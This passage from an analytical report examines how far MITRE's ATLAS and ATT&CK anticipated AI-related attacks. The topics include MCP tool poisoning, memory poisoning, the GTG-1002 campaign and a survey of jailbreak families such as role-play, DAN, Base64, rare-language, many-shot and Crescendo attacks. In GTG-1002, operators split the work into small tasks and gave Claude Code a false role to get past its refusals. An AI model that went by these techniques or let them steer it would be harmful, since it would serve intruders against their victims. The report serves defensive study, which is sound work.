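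The comparison with malicious use is more favourable to ATLAS. Of the five techniques with a known date of malicious use, two were listed before that use. The sample is small and favours attacks publicised enough to be dated, so two out of five isn't a good estimate of ATLAS's recall. It does show that entries can come either before or after malicious use.

The lead on memory poisoning may also be shorter than five months, because Microsoft confirmed the attacks in February 2026 and they must have started earlier. The start date is also uncertain for another entry from September 2025, on changes to an agent's configuration. SmarterArticles reports that by August 2026 attackers were planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust from one session to the next. MITRE seems to have listed this technique before it became common, but the first victim may have been attacked before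 the listing.

The case that ATLAS came before the attacks is stronger for AI software. Security engineers had known for years that attackers could reach many victims at once by compromising a supplier. In May 2021, MITRE applied this idea to the software used to build AI models, and nineteen months later someone attacked PyTorch this way. Applying a familiar attack to a new kind of product is useful foresight, but it takes less imagination than predicting that a model will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

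### Was ATLAS late for poisoned tools?

Whether the ATLAS entry for poisoned agent tools came before or after the attacks depends on how broadly the class of attack is defined. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets one program offer functions to another. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool posing as a source of random facts could steal a user's WhatsApp messages. The tool behaved normally at first, then changed its description to include instructions that made the agent misuse a legitimate WhatsApp tool the user had already approved.

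In September 2025, the security firm Koi found a malicious tool in real use. It helped agents send email through the Postmark service and secretly sent copies to the tool's maker. MITRE's entry for a poisoned agent tool dates from 30 January 2026, four months later. A related entry, on agent tools as part of the supply chain, followed at the end of March.

But ATLAS had contained an entry called "Malicious Package" since March 2025. It covers software that looks useful for an AI task and does harm once a user installs it. The Postmark tool was a package of this kind, so on this broader reading the ATLAS entry came six months before the attack.

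"Malicious Package" is narrow enough to be useful against the Postmark tool, because an engineer who inspects the code of new packages and refuses automatic updates has a good chance of catching it. It works less well for the WhatsApp attack, because the harmful part was text that only a language model would act on, and it appeared after the user had approved the tool. To stop that attack, an engineer would have to recheck tool descriptions whenever they change, or keep one tool's description from influencing how the agent uses another. ATLAS had no entry that would have led an engineer to either defence until 2026.

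So ATLAS had an entry before the attack that first occurred in the wild, but its entry for the attack researchers had demonstrated came late. ATLAS covered two of the five dated attacks in time if only the narrower class counts, and three if "Malicious Package" also counts.

ATLAS now has at least three entries that could apply to a single malicious tool. "Poisoned AI Agent Tool" covers the agent's use of the tool, and the supply-chain entry covers how it reached the victim. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers an attacker who tampers with a harmless tool that is already installed. Separate entries help defenders see different places to intervene, but they also make the number of techniques a poor measure of how many kinds of attack MITRE has recognised.

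### When the date of an entry is misleading

MITRE revises entries after creating them, so an entry's creation date can be older than some of its text. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, has a copy of the ATLAS list from November 2024, titled *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*. In that copy, the entry on AI software has four sentences about popular frameworks and open-source implementations of algorithms. The July 2026 version of the entry also covers configuration files, example notebooks, and malicious packages with names that language models have made up, but its creation date is still 13 May 2021.

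A fair test of whether an ATLAS entry came before an attack has to use the entry's text from before the incident, because the creation date can mislead. Suppose a developer installs a malicious package tomorrow because a model recommended a name that didn't exist until an attacker registered it. The relevant entry was created in 2021, which would suggest that MITRE foresaw the attack then, but its text still didn't cover this kind of attack in November 2024.

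MITRE also renames entries. "AI Agent Tool Invocation" was called "LLM Plugin Compromise" until September 2025. MITRE deserves credit for recognising in the original entry that an attacker could use a model's connections to other software. But a reader who sees the new name next to the 2023 date might think the entry covered today's agents from the start.

Some creation dates in the file are later than the true ones. The lateral movement tactic is dated October 2025, but the first ATLAS release, in June 2021, already included it along with ATT&CK's 13 other tactics. MITRE evidently removed it and later put it back. The 36 oldest techniques in the sample are all dated 13 May 2021, so some of them may go back to the 2020 matrix. An error of a few months hardly affects the table above, but a larger study should use archived copies instead of the dates in the current file.

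### A search for missing threats

Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, looked for threats that ATLAS lacked. They collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about harm involving AI) and 55 from the research literature. They also examined 854 code repositories for vulnerable software. Agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, went through more than 300 articles and linked the threats to attackers' techniques, software weaknesses and stages of a model's development.

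They report several threats as previously unrecorded, including the theft of commercial language models through their APIs and jailbreaks that exploit a model's comparisons between answers. Some may be real gaps. But one ATLAS technique can cover several attacks from the literature, so ATLAS had not necessarily missed 67 of the 93 threats.

For example, ATLAS has had an entry for model theft since May 2021, covering attackers who query a private model repeatedly and train their own copy on the answers. The entry doesn't mention language models by name, and some newer attacks recover part of the original model instead of imitating it. Whether ATLAS has a gap here depends on whether those attacks need a separate entry or the general technique is enough.

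Having a language model extract the threats makes this harder to settle. The model may split one threat into two because two papers use different words, or fail to recognise an ATLAS technique that MITRE has since renamed. It can also invent a connection that neither source makes. To estimate how many threats were missing from ATLAS, two people would need to compare a sample with a dated copy, without seeing each other's answers or the model's.

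The study also searches sources that already existed, so even a perfect match between ATLAS and the literature would show only that the two fit in hindsight. However, if a threat appeared in a paper long before it appeared in ATLAS, that would be good evidence that ATLAS was late to add it.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE has recently tried to respond faster. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), released on 9 February, reports an investigation of OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. The analysts mapped several incidents to ATLAS tactics and techniques and diagrammed the order of the steps. They then looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers depend on and that defenders could therefore block to good effect.

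The investigation produced seven new techniques, according to the wiki page *MITRE ATLAS*, and also used existing ones. In one case study, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that hidden instructions on a web page could bring an OpenClaw agent under an attacker's control. PromptRiskDB lists this case under prompt injection, which had been in ATLAS since 2023. The entry method was therefore familiar, but the command and control that followed was rare among the promptware cases.

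The HiddenLayer case is dated 3 February, six days before the announcement. MITRE had added prompt injection itself thirteen months after it was demonstrated. MITRE also classes the case as an exercise rather than an incident, so here it was responding to researchers before any known criminal use of that attack.

A technique new to ATLAS isn't necessarily new to security. For example, on 30 January 2026 MITRE added an entry for malicious links and connected it to a technique already in ATT&CK. The entry's example is an agent that accepts connections from any website because nobody configured it to check where they come from. Web developers have long had to guard against this mistake. Of the 52 entries counted above, 13 have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and an engineer who had applied ordinary security methods to the agent might not have needed ATLAS for those.

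Investigations like this take effort, and OpenClaw was an obvious candidate because it was so widely discussed. An obscure agent used by a few hospitals would be less likely to be investigated within a week. Cunningham and Dotter describe the rapid response reports as a process for "major AI events", which is sensible but leaves smaller products to the slower route.

### Can a record of known attacks look ahead?

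Since ATLAS requires evidence for every technique, it can't list an attack that nobody has tried or described. Critics of such catalogues conclude that they prepare defenders for the previous attack. MITRE partly addresses this with maturity labels, which allow it to list a technique before criminals use it. It had listed memory poisoning, for example, before Microsoft confirmed that attackers were using it. Rapid investigations also shorten the delay between an attack and its entry in ATLAS.

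This answer works best for a company worried about criminals who copy published attacks, since an entry that comes ten months after a demonstration may still arrive in time. It works less well for people designing a new kind of product. In early 2024, a developer adding memory to a chatbot would have found nothing about poisoned memory in ATLAS. With STRIDE, the same developer would at least have had to consider tampering with the memory store. They might have thought only of an intruder editing the notes, as in the email assistant, but the question would have come up before the product went on sale.

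Researchers could also use some ATLAS entries to test how well it anticipates attacks. On 31 July 2026, MITRE added a technique in which an attacker changes the template that comes with a downloaded model and is used to assemble its prompts. The attacker can then insert instructions without altering the model itself. MITRE labels the technique "demonstrated", but it is one of eight entries, among the 16 later ones in the sample, with no recorded malicious use. If researchers save the present wording and check these eight entries against incidents in 2027 and 2028, they can find out how many of the techniques attackers went on to use, and how many new attacks were not on the list.

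## What happened when real misuse was mapped to ATT&CK?

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. When people use an AI system to break into someone else's network, their actions belong in ATT&CK, because the victim's computers are ordinary ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well such actions fit ATT&CK in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers mapped all 13,873 recorded actions to ATT&CK, but concluded that it had no entry for the behaviour that made the worst attackers dangerous.

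### From a banned account to a list of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It banned more than 832 in that year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched these to version 18 of the matrix. For example, if someone had asked Claude to write a program that copies files from other people's computers, and then to help hide it from antivirus software, the analysts might have recorded "Data from Local System" and "Obfuscated Files or Information".

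This procedure makes a perfect fit less surprising. An account whose activity resembled nothing in ATT&CK would have been hard to map, so it was less likely to enter the sample. The analysts were also looking for techniques, so anything else about an attack was unlikely to be recorded among the 13,873 observations. Guru and colleagues give no figure for how often two analysts would choose the same technique.

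Part of the result does count as recall in advance, because about the last five months of the study came after MITRE had finalised the list. Version 18 was the October 2025 update, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025). During those months, people who misused Claude for hacking still asked for help with actions that MITRE had already catalogued. Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the actions date from then.

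| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or avoiding security software | 55% |
| Lateral movement, from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of the people misusing the model wanted help with preparation, and far fewer used it while moving around inside a victim's network. The median account mapped to 16 ATT&CK techniques.

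### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score out of 100, which adds up three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model able to help with the harm, and an interface that can automate it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

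Claude itself grades the person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Safety classifiers and human investigators contribute to the impact score.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to notice attackers early. Suppose someone has used Claude to write working malware but hasn't released it, and scores 30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Adding gives 55, while multiplying gives 0. The total measures how concerning an account is, but has the drawback of not predicting whether an attack will succeed.

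Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Several other techniques that intruders use after breaking in were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the full sample. They included logging in to machines remotely, copying stored passwords, packing up collected data, and installing a web shell, which is a page on a server that accepts an intruder's commands.

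The number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27), as did the person's technical skill with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). Risk did not differ significantly by interface, even though the scoring gives more points to tools that can automate an attack.

Some of the link between lateral movement and risk may come from how risk was scored. Someone moving through a real network has a real victim, which should raise the impact score. Guru and colleagues checked whether technical skill was driving their results, and the ranking hardly changed when they removed it (a rank correlation of 0.96), but that check doesn't cover impact.

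The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards live operations, but accept that better detection may have contributed. The figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so they may not reflect everyone who misuses Claude.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

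One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. MITRE describes it as an espionage group probably linked to China. In September 2025 it targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to widely available security-testing tools. To get around the agent's refusals, they divided the work into small tasks and gave it a false role.

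The agent then did most of the work. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and used them to reach more machines, often deciding what to try next without human input. People chose the overall direction and approved the final removal of data. Guru and colleagues report that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic made the campaign public in November 2025.

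By their count, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because an agent connected the techniques and carried them out with little help.

### How everything can fit while a class is missing

Imagine two break-ins at the web shop.

| | First break-in | Second break-in | Place in ATT&CK 18 |
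|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | SQL injection | SQL injection | Yes |
| Next step | Copying stored passwords | Copying stored passwords | Yes |
| Next step | Logging in to other machines | Logging in to other machines | Yes |
| Last step | Copying out customer records | Copying out customer records | Yes |
| Who chooses the steps | A person | An agent | No |
| Time taken | Nine days | Two hours | No |

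If an analyst counts steps, fit afterwards is 4/4 for both break-ins. This count leaves out the last two rows because they describe the break-in as a whole. Anthropic's 13,873 out of 13,873 has the same limitation. Each thing the attackers did fit an ATT&CK category, but the figure doesn't measure whether ATT&CK could describe how they combined those actions.

The missing class would be useful to the shop. An employee who reviews security alarms every morning would have several chances to stop the first intruder but probably none to stop the second. To stop the second, the shop needs software that can block a suspicious login immediately.

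MITRE has since added the GTG-1002 campaign to ATT&CK as C0062, with 26 techniques and sub-techniques. The page shows how analysts can make a new kind of attack fit old entries. MITRE lists the attackers' own servers, which coordinated the agent's tools and tracked its progress, under "Compromise Infrastructure: Server", an entry for taking over other people's servers. It lists the agent's running notes on the attack under "Generate Content", which it wrote mainly for material that deceives or persuades people. "Automated Collection" comes closer, since MITRE notes there that the agent gathered data without human direction, but it covers only one part of the operation.

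The page's introduction explains that agents carried out the operations with minimal human involvement, which made the campaign unusual. The technique numbers don't record this, so a program that compares attackers by those numbers won't detect it.

The two organisations also mapped the same campaign differently. Guru and colleagues name three techniques as partial signs of how much the agent did: remote login, exploiting remote services and packing up data. MITRE's table includes none of these, and it has no techniques from the lateral movement tactic, although the introduction mentions lateral movement and Anthropic found it to be the best marker of high risk. Two analysts can therefore both fit a campaign completely to ATT&CK and still produce lists that would lead a defender to different conclusions.

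### Should ATT&CK describe who directs an attack?

A defender of ATT&CK could reply that nothing is missing, because the matrix describes what intruders do, not who or what directs them. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), MITRE takes this view, holding that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports similar findings from research released around that August's Black Hat security conference.

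This is right for many defences. If the web shop fixes the search box, SQL injection fails whether a person or an agent attempts it. ATT&CK also doesn't have separate techniques for experts and beginners. Anthropic could read the instructions that GTG-1002 gave to Claude, but victims may be unable to tell what was directing an attack. An entry that most defenders can't recognise in their own records would be hard to use.

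But ATT&CK already includes actions that victims can't see. "Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence" covers getting access to AI tools, which an attacker can do months before choosing a victim. Victims often can see an attack's speed, though. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from the water industry's security body, describes a January 2026 attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, by someone with no demonstrated expertise in industrial control systems. Within hours of entering the utility's office network, the attacker had found and pursued a route towards those systems.

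The reply is therefore a good reason not to add "directed by an agent" as a technique, but it doesn't show that ATT&CK can leave this information out. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the matrix and describe how an agent links techniques. MITRE could do this by recording, for each campaign, which decisions people made and which they left to an agent. A yes or no would be too crude, because people approved the final theft even in the GTG-1002 campaign, and WaterISAC considers attacks of this kind "not yet autonomous".

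The information would probably apply to more than one attacker. Trend Micro, a security company, found two campaigns in Latin America in which AI agents carried out attacks from initial entry to data theft. The two groups worked independently but used agents in very similar ways.

### How quickly did ATT&CK catch up?

Version 19 of ATT&CK came out on 28 April 2026. Hermes Codex, a security website, lists C0062 among the additions, along with two techniques. "Query Public AI Services" covers using a chatbot to research a target, and "Generate Content" covers making text, images, audio or video for an attack.

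Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026, with a campaign page for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine federal and state agencies, as described in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The attack on the Monterrey water utility was part of the same campaign, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

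The new version also gave prompt injection its own entries in ATT&CK. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees) lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately under the execution tactic, which covers ways of running an attacker's commands. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, also reports an addition for stealing data through AI agents.

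| Addition to ATT&CK | First use or demonstration | First public account | Date in ATT&CK | Lag after first use | Lag after public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 campaign | September 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 | 7 months | 5 months |
| Breach of Mexican government systems | December 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 | Almost 10 months | 7½ months |
| Using public AI services to research targets | Hard to date | February 2024 or earlier | April 2026 | – | At least 26 months |
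| Prompt injection | September 2022 | September 2022 | October 2026 | 49 months | 49 months |

The release schedule explains much of the delay for the two campaigns. ATT&CK has a major release every six months. Anthropic announced GTG-1002 the month after version 18, and the campaign appeared in the next major release. For the Mexican breach, the security company Gambit published a first account on 24 February 2026, but VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates Gambit's full technical report to 10 April, which left MITRE 18 days before version 19.

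The schedule can't explain the other two delays. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, the entry on researching targets cites a Microsoft report from 14 February 2024. According to the citation, MITRE retrieved the report on 11 March 2024, so it knew of the report for about two years before creating the entry. Older ATT&CK entries on searching websites and obtaining AI tools already covered some of attackers' use of chatbots, but the new entry is more specific.

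Prompt injection got its own entry in ATT&CK in version 20, three years after it was added to ATLAS in October 2023. Companies that relied on ATT&CK alone had to wait for that entry. Version 19 mentioned prompt injection only as one use of invisible characters in emails and documents.

Guru and colleagues published their criticism in June 2026 and were discussing changes with MITRE at the time. None of the additions that Rees and 三村 name in the October release covers an agent directing a whole intrusion. ATT&CK now has two campaign pages about attacks that relied heavily on AI agents, but defenders must still read the descriptions to learn how much the agents did.

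New versions of ATT&CK can also make old mappings harder to compare. The most common tactic in Anthropic's study was defence evasion, which 84% of the accounts used. Five weeks before Guru and colleagues published their results, MITRE split that tactic into two, stealth and defence impairment. Anyone repeating the study with the current version will have to reclassify the old results before looking for a trend.

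### Misuse without a break-in

A person can do serious harm with a language model or image generator without entering anyone's network. ATT&CK covers some of this misuse, mostly where it resembles preparation for an intrusion. "Generate Content" mentions fraud and influence activities. Version 19 also added a general technique for social engineering, or manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants.

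Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, built an older taxonomy from about 200 misuse incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Some of its categories cover attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection, while others cover exploiting the systems' capabilities, such as by imitating a real person or running fake accounts. Three invented cases show how this taxonomy differs from ATT&CK.

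| Case | Closest entries in ATT&CK 19 | Closest category in Marchal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tells an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice | Generate Content, Impersonation, Financial Theft | Impersonation |
| An office worker makes a sexual image of a colleague | Generate Content, for making the image | Non-consensual intimate imagery |
| A hundred fake accounts praise a candidate | Generate Content, Establish Accounts | Sockpuppeting |

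ATT&CK works well for the false invoice. The company can follow the fraud from the fake voice to the payment, and might then require clerks to call back on a known number before sending money. ATT&CK works less well when a scammer phones a pensioner at home, because the victim has no security team and no network to monitor. MITRE has made a separate catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework. iThome's *MITRE*, a Taiwanese news page, reported in May 2026 that the framework breaks fraud into tactics and techniques so that banks' fraud and security teams can share information. MITRE hopes to extend it from finance to other industries.

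ATT&CK covers how the fake accounts are prepared but little of their effect on the public. The operator of a social network needs to know whether the accounts act together, how many people see their posts and whether anyone believes them. An analyst could use "Establish Accounts" to record that the accounts exist, but the same entry applies to a criminal who needs one false profile for a phishing email.

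The sexual image fits ATT&CK worst. It harms the colleague, who didn't consent to it and may see it passed around the office. An analyst could still file it under "Generate Content", since the office worker made a picture, and the fit after the fact would again be complete. But that entry doesn't lead an engineer to ask whether an image generator should refuse requests to undress a real person, or how a victim can get the picture removed. The category in Marchal and colleagues' taxonomy does, because it identifies the harm as well as the method.

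Marchal and colleagues found that most of the reported misuse took little technical skill. People mainly used easily accessible features, often to influence opinion, commit fraud or make money. Anthropic's study two years later, by Guru and colleagues, is hard to compare with theirs because it covered only cyber misuse and would have left out sexual images and fake accounts, however common they were. Media reports have the opposite bias, because journalists are more likely to hear about a fake video of a politician than about someone asking a chatbot to disguise malware.

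According to both studies, a person needn't be an expert to do harm, but the AI's contribution differed. Marchal and colleagues' categories for exploiting a model's abilities mostly concern realistic pictures, voices and text that people used to deceive or hurt someone. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the agent carried out the actions itself, and none of these categories describes an agent that breaks into a company. The taxonomy therefore has much the same gap as version 18 of ATT&CK, even though it was based on very different incidents.

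AI companies' reports now supply some of the evidence for ATT&CK. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is the main source for C0062, and MITRE cites a February 2026 report from Google's threat analysts in its new entries on researching targets and writing deceptive material. Those entries appeared about ten weeks after Google's report, compared with two years after Microsoft's. But these companies can't see requests made to a downloaded model running on a home computer. If the office worker made the image that way, the colleague, the employer or the police would have to report it before it could appear in a catalogue.

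## Were the main kinds of jailbreak foreseen?

The GTG-1002 operators got past Claude's refusals partly by giving it a false role, a technique that was already at least three years old. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reported that an Anthropic model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character. The researchers found these "roleplay attacks" through informal testing, before ChatGPT existed. Their main dataset, produced by about 300 testers, did not include them, and the researchers warned that people may discover kinds of attack that no taxonomy covers.

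OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users broke its safeguards within a day. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post, collected requests framed as acting, fiction and poetry. A post in the AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) adds two other methods, pretending to change the model's mode and insisting that the model has already agreed to the task. Users later developed DAN, short for "do anything now", which Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes as a character with different rules from OpenAI's.

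### When each family appeared

Researchers found most of the later families of jailbreak. In the table, "optimised" means that software changes an input step by step, keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely.

| Family | What the attacker does | First public report | Closest ATT&CK or ATLAS entry at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Gives the model a character that wouldn't refuse | By September 2022 | No close one |
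| Optimised images | Alters an image that accompanies the request | June 2023 | Evading a model (ATLAS) |
| Encodings | Writes the request in a code that the model can read | By July 2023 | Obfuscated files (ATT&CK) |
| Optimised suffixes | Adds a string of tokens to the request | July 2023 | Evading a model (ATLAS) |
| Rare languages | Translates the request | October 2023 | No close one |
| Long-context examples | Fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies | April 2024 | Jailbreaks in general (ATLAS) |
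| Gradual pressure | Starts harmlessly and escalates over several messages | April 2024 | Jailbreaks in general (ATLAS) |
| Audio | Speaks the request or alters a recording | By May 2024 | Evading a model, jailbreaks in general (ATLAS) |

Optimised images are probably the kind of jailbreak that earlier threat lists came closest to covering. By 2023, researchers had known for a decade that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and ATLAS has covered such attacks since 2021. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used the same approach to make chat models that accept images produce toxic text.

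Carlini and colleagues had less success with text alone. Against Vicuna, a model with safety training, the best existing method worked in at most 8% of cases. But the existing methods failed to find hostile inputs that the researchers knew existed, so the low figure was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed. The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published one in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with agreement.

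The conjecture may be less impressive as a forecast than it looks, because Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the July paper and may already have known how that work was going.

It is also debatable whether an entry on evasion covers jailbreaks at all. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that the classic attacks make a model err, while a jailbreak gets it to use an ability it has. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, likewise puts jailbreaks under prompt injection, separate from evasion. An engineer who read ATLAS in 2021 would have looked for inputs that a model gets wrong. They might have thought of altered images and perhaps strange suffixes, but probably not of asking a chatbot to act in a play.

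The ATT&CK entry helps only partly with encodings. Security engineers know that attackers disguise files to get past a scanner, and that the scanner should decode a file before checking it. The same remedy works for a filter in front of a language model, but not for the model's own refusals, because the model has no separate step for decoding a request before checking it.

ATLAS already had a general entry for jailbreaks when researchers described jailbreaks based on long-context examples and on gradual pressure. Both kinds count as foreseen if "jailbreak" is a wide enough class. But an engineer who prepared for jailbreaks by checking each message separately would have missed a conversation in which no single message looked harmful.

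### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues tried to explain why jailbreaks work rather than list them. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set the third aim against the other two, which Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. For example, an attacker may ask the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a plain greeting, the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

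The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a wide range of text, but its safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. It can therefore understand some requests that it has not learned to refuse. Claude v1.3 refused to help with cutting down a stop sign when the request was in English, but answered when the same request was written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols.

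The first explanation also fits DAN, which combines detailed instructions with a fixed opening for each answer, but DAN was already famous when the explanation was proposed. Wei and colleagues then used their two explanations to design new attacks, which they tested on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and another 317 that they didn't look at until they had collected the data. The new attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 based on the companies' tests, and did better than existing jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any answer on the topic, whether or not it was accurate.

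So people could use the account to generate attacks as well as classify them. An engineer can list every form of input the model understands and ask whether the safety training included it, much as one goes through the elements of a diagram in STRIDE per element.

### Which later families follow from this account?

Jailbreaks that use rare languages follow most directly from the account. In July 2023, GPT-4 could read languages that were probably scarce in its safety training, so an engineer using the account had good reason to test them. Three months later, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic worked nearly half the time, compared with under 1% in English. An attacker who could try several rare languages succeeded about 79% of the time. Attacks using a single more common language succeeded less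 than 15% of the time.

Audio jailbreaks follow in the same way once a model accepts speech, because safety training on text may not carry over to audio. Optimised images also fit the account by Wei and colleagues, but Carlini and colleagues had published them a month before it appeared.

It is less clear whether gradual pressure was foreseen. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that begins with a general question and escalates by referring to the model's own replies. It may work because safety training includes too few conversations that turn harmful slowly, or because the model's tendency to continue a conversation outweighs its tendency to refuse, but both explanations are easy to give afterwards. Wei and colleagues' theory could accommodate gradual pressure, but their experiments were unlikely to discover it because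 they defined a jailbreak as a single modified prompt and rewrote Anthropic's red-team dialogues as standalone requests. In any case, users had been gradually overcoming ChatGPT's refusals with reminders since its first week.

Some defences have the same weakness. Circuit breakers are a type of training that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce something harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) cites earlier tests in which circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers succeeded 54.2% of the time. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the figures come from different experiments and the program that scored Crescendo sometimes classified results differently from the researchers.

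Long-context examples, which Anthropic described in April 2024, also fit both explanations. The model continues the pattern of compliant answers, which its training on text prediction encourages, and the prompt is much longer than typical safety examples. The attack became practical only when models could accept such long prompts, so the engineer would have had to update the list of inputs as the product changed.

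Researchers classify optimised suffixes in different ways. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) puts them under competing objectives, because the search aims to make the model begin its reply agreeably. Iyer and colleagues put them under obfuscation, which is closer to mismatched generalisation. Zou and colleagues' suffix attack appeared in the same month as the account that proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and neither idea implies that one meaningless string would work on many requests.

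Best-of-N jailbreaking fits least well. The attacker submits many slight variations of a request until one succeeds, so part of the attack is persistence. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of the attack, which allows comparisons between models and suggests defences. The paper describes the attack as "already established", so here too the theory came after the discovery.

### Are the two explanations too broad?

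If a capable model answers a request that its developers trained it to refuse, either the training didn't extend to that kind of input, or it did and something else outweighed it. These two explanations cover nearly every jailbreak by definition, so it is unsurprising that *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses them as its two categories, while noting that new attacks continue to appear. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes jailbreaks as working at several stages of a model's processing rather than through a single loophole.

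MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs benchmarks, deals with overlap between categories by requiring each test prompt to go into exactly one, chosen by how the prompt manipulates the model. This makes results reproducible, but it doesn't make the categories more useful for anticipating a new mechanism.

The mismatched generalisation account is more useful when it leads to a specific prediction that could turn out wrong. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to predict that techniques a model resists individually will succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. The paper reports that its compound attacks support this prediction.

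Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, and that new abilities could make mismatched generalisation worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and rare languages often got past refusals but produced poor answers. The paper suggests that such attacks may become more dangerous as models get better at those languages and ciphers, which agrees with the earlier prediction but is also a forecast.

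They also argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that dedicated classifiers that check exchanges with the model have become the main safeguard in commercial products, because they did best under extensive red teaming. Developers have thus stopped relying on refusal training alone, which is roughly what the account recommended. The paper also cites research showing that the loss in answer quality from a jailbreak ranges from almost nothing for long-context examples to over 90% for some attacks in which another model rewrites the request, so a jailbreak can succeed without producing a useful answer.

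### 932 papers and 507 kinds of attack

Other researchers build their lists from the attacks themselves. Howard (2025), in *InjectLab*, used published research, known exploits and jailbreaks shared by users to arrange 19 techniques under six tactics in the style of ATT&CK. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks did this on a much larger scale in their May 2026 study.

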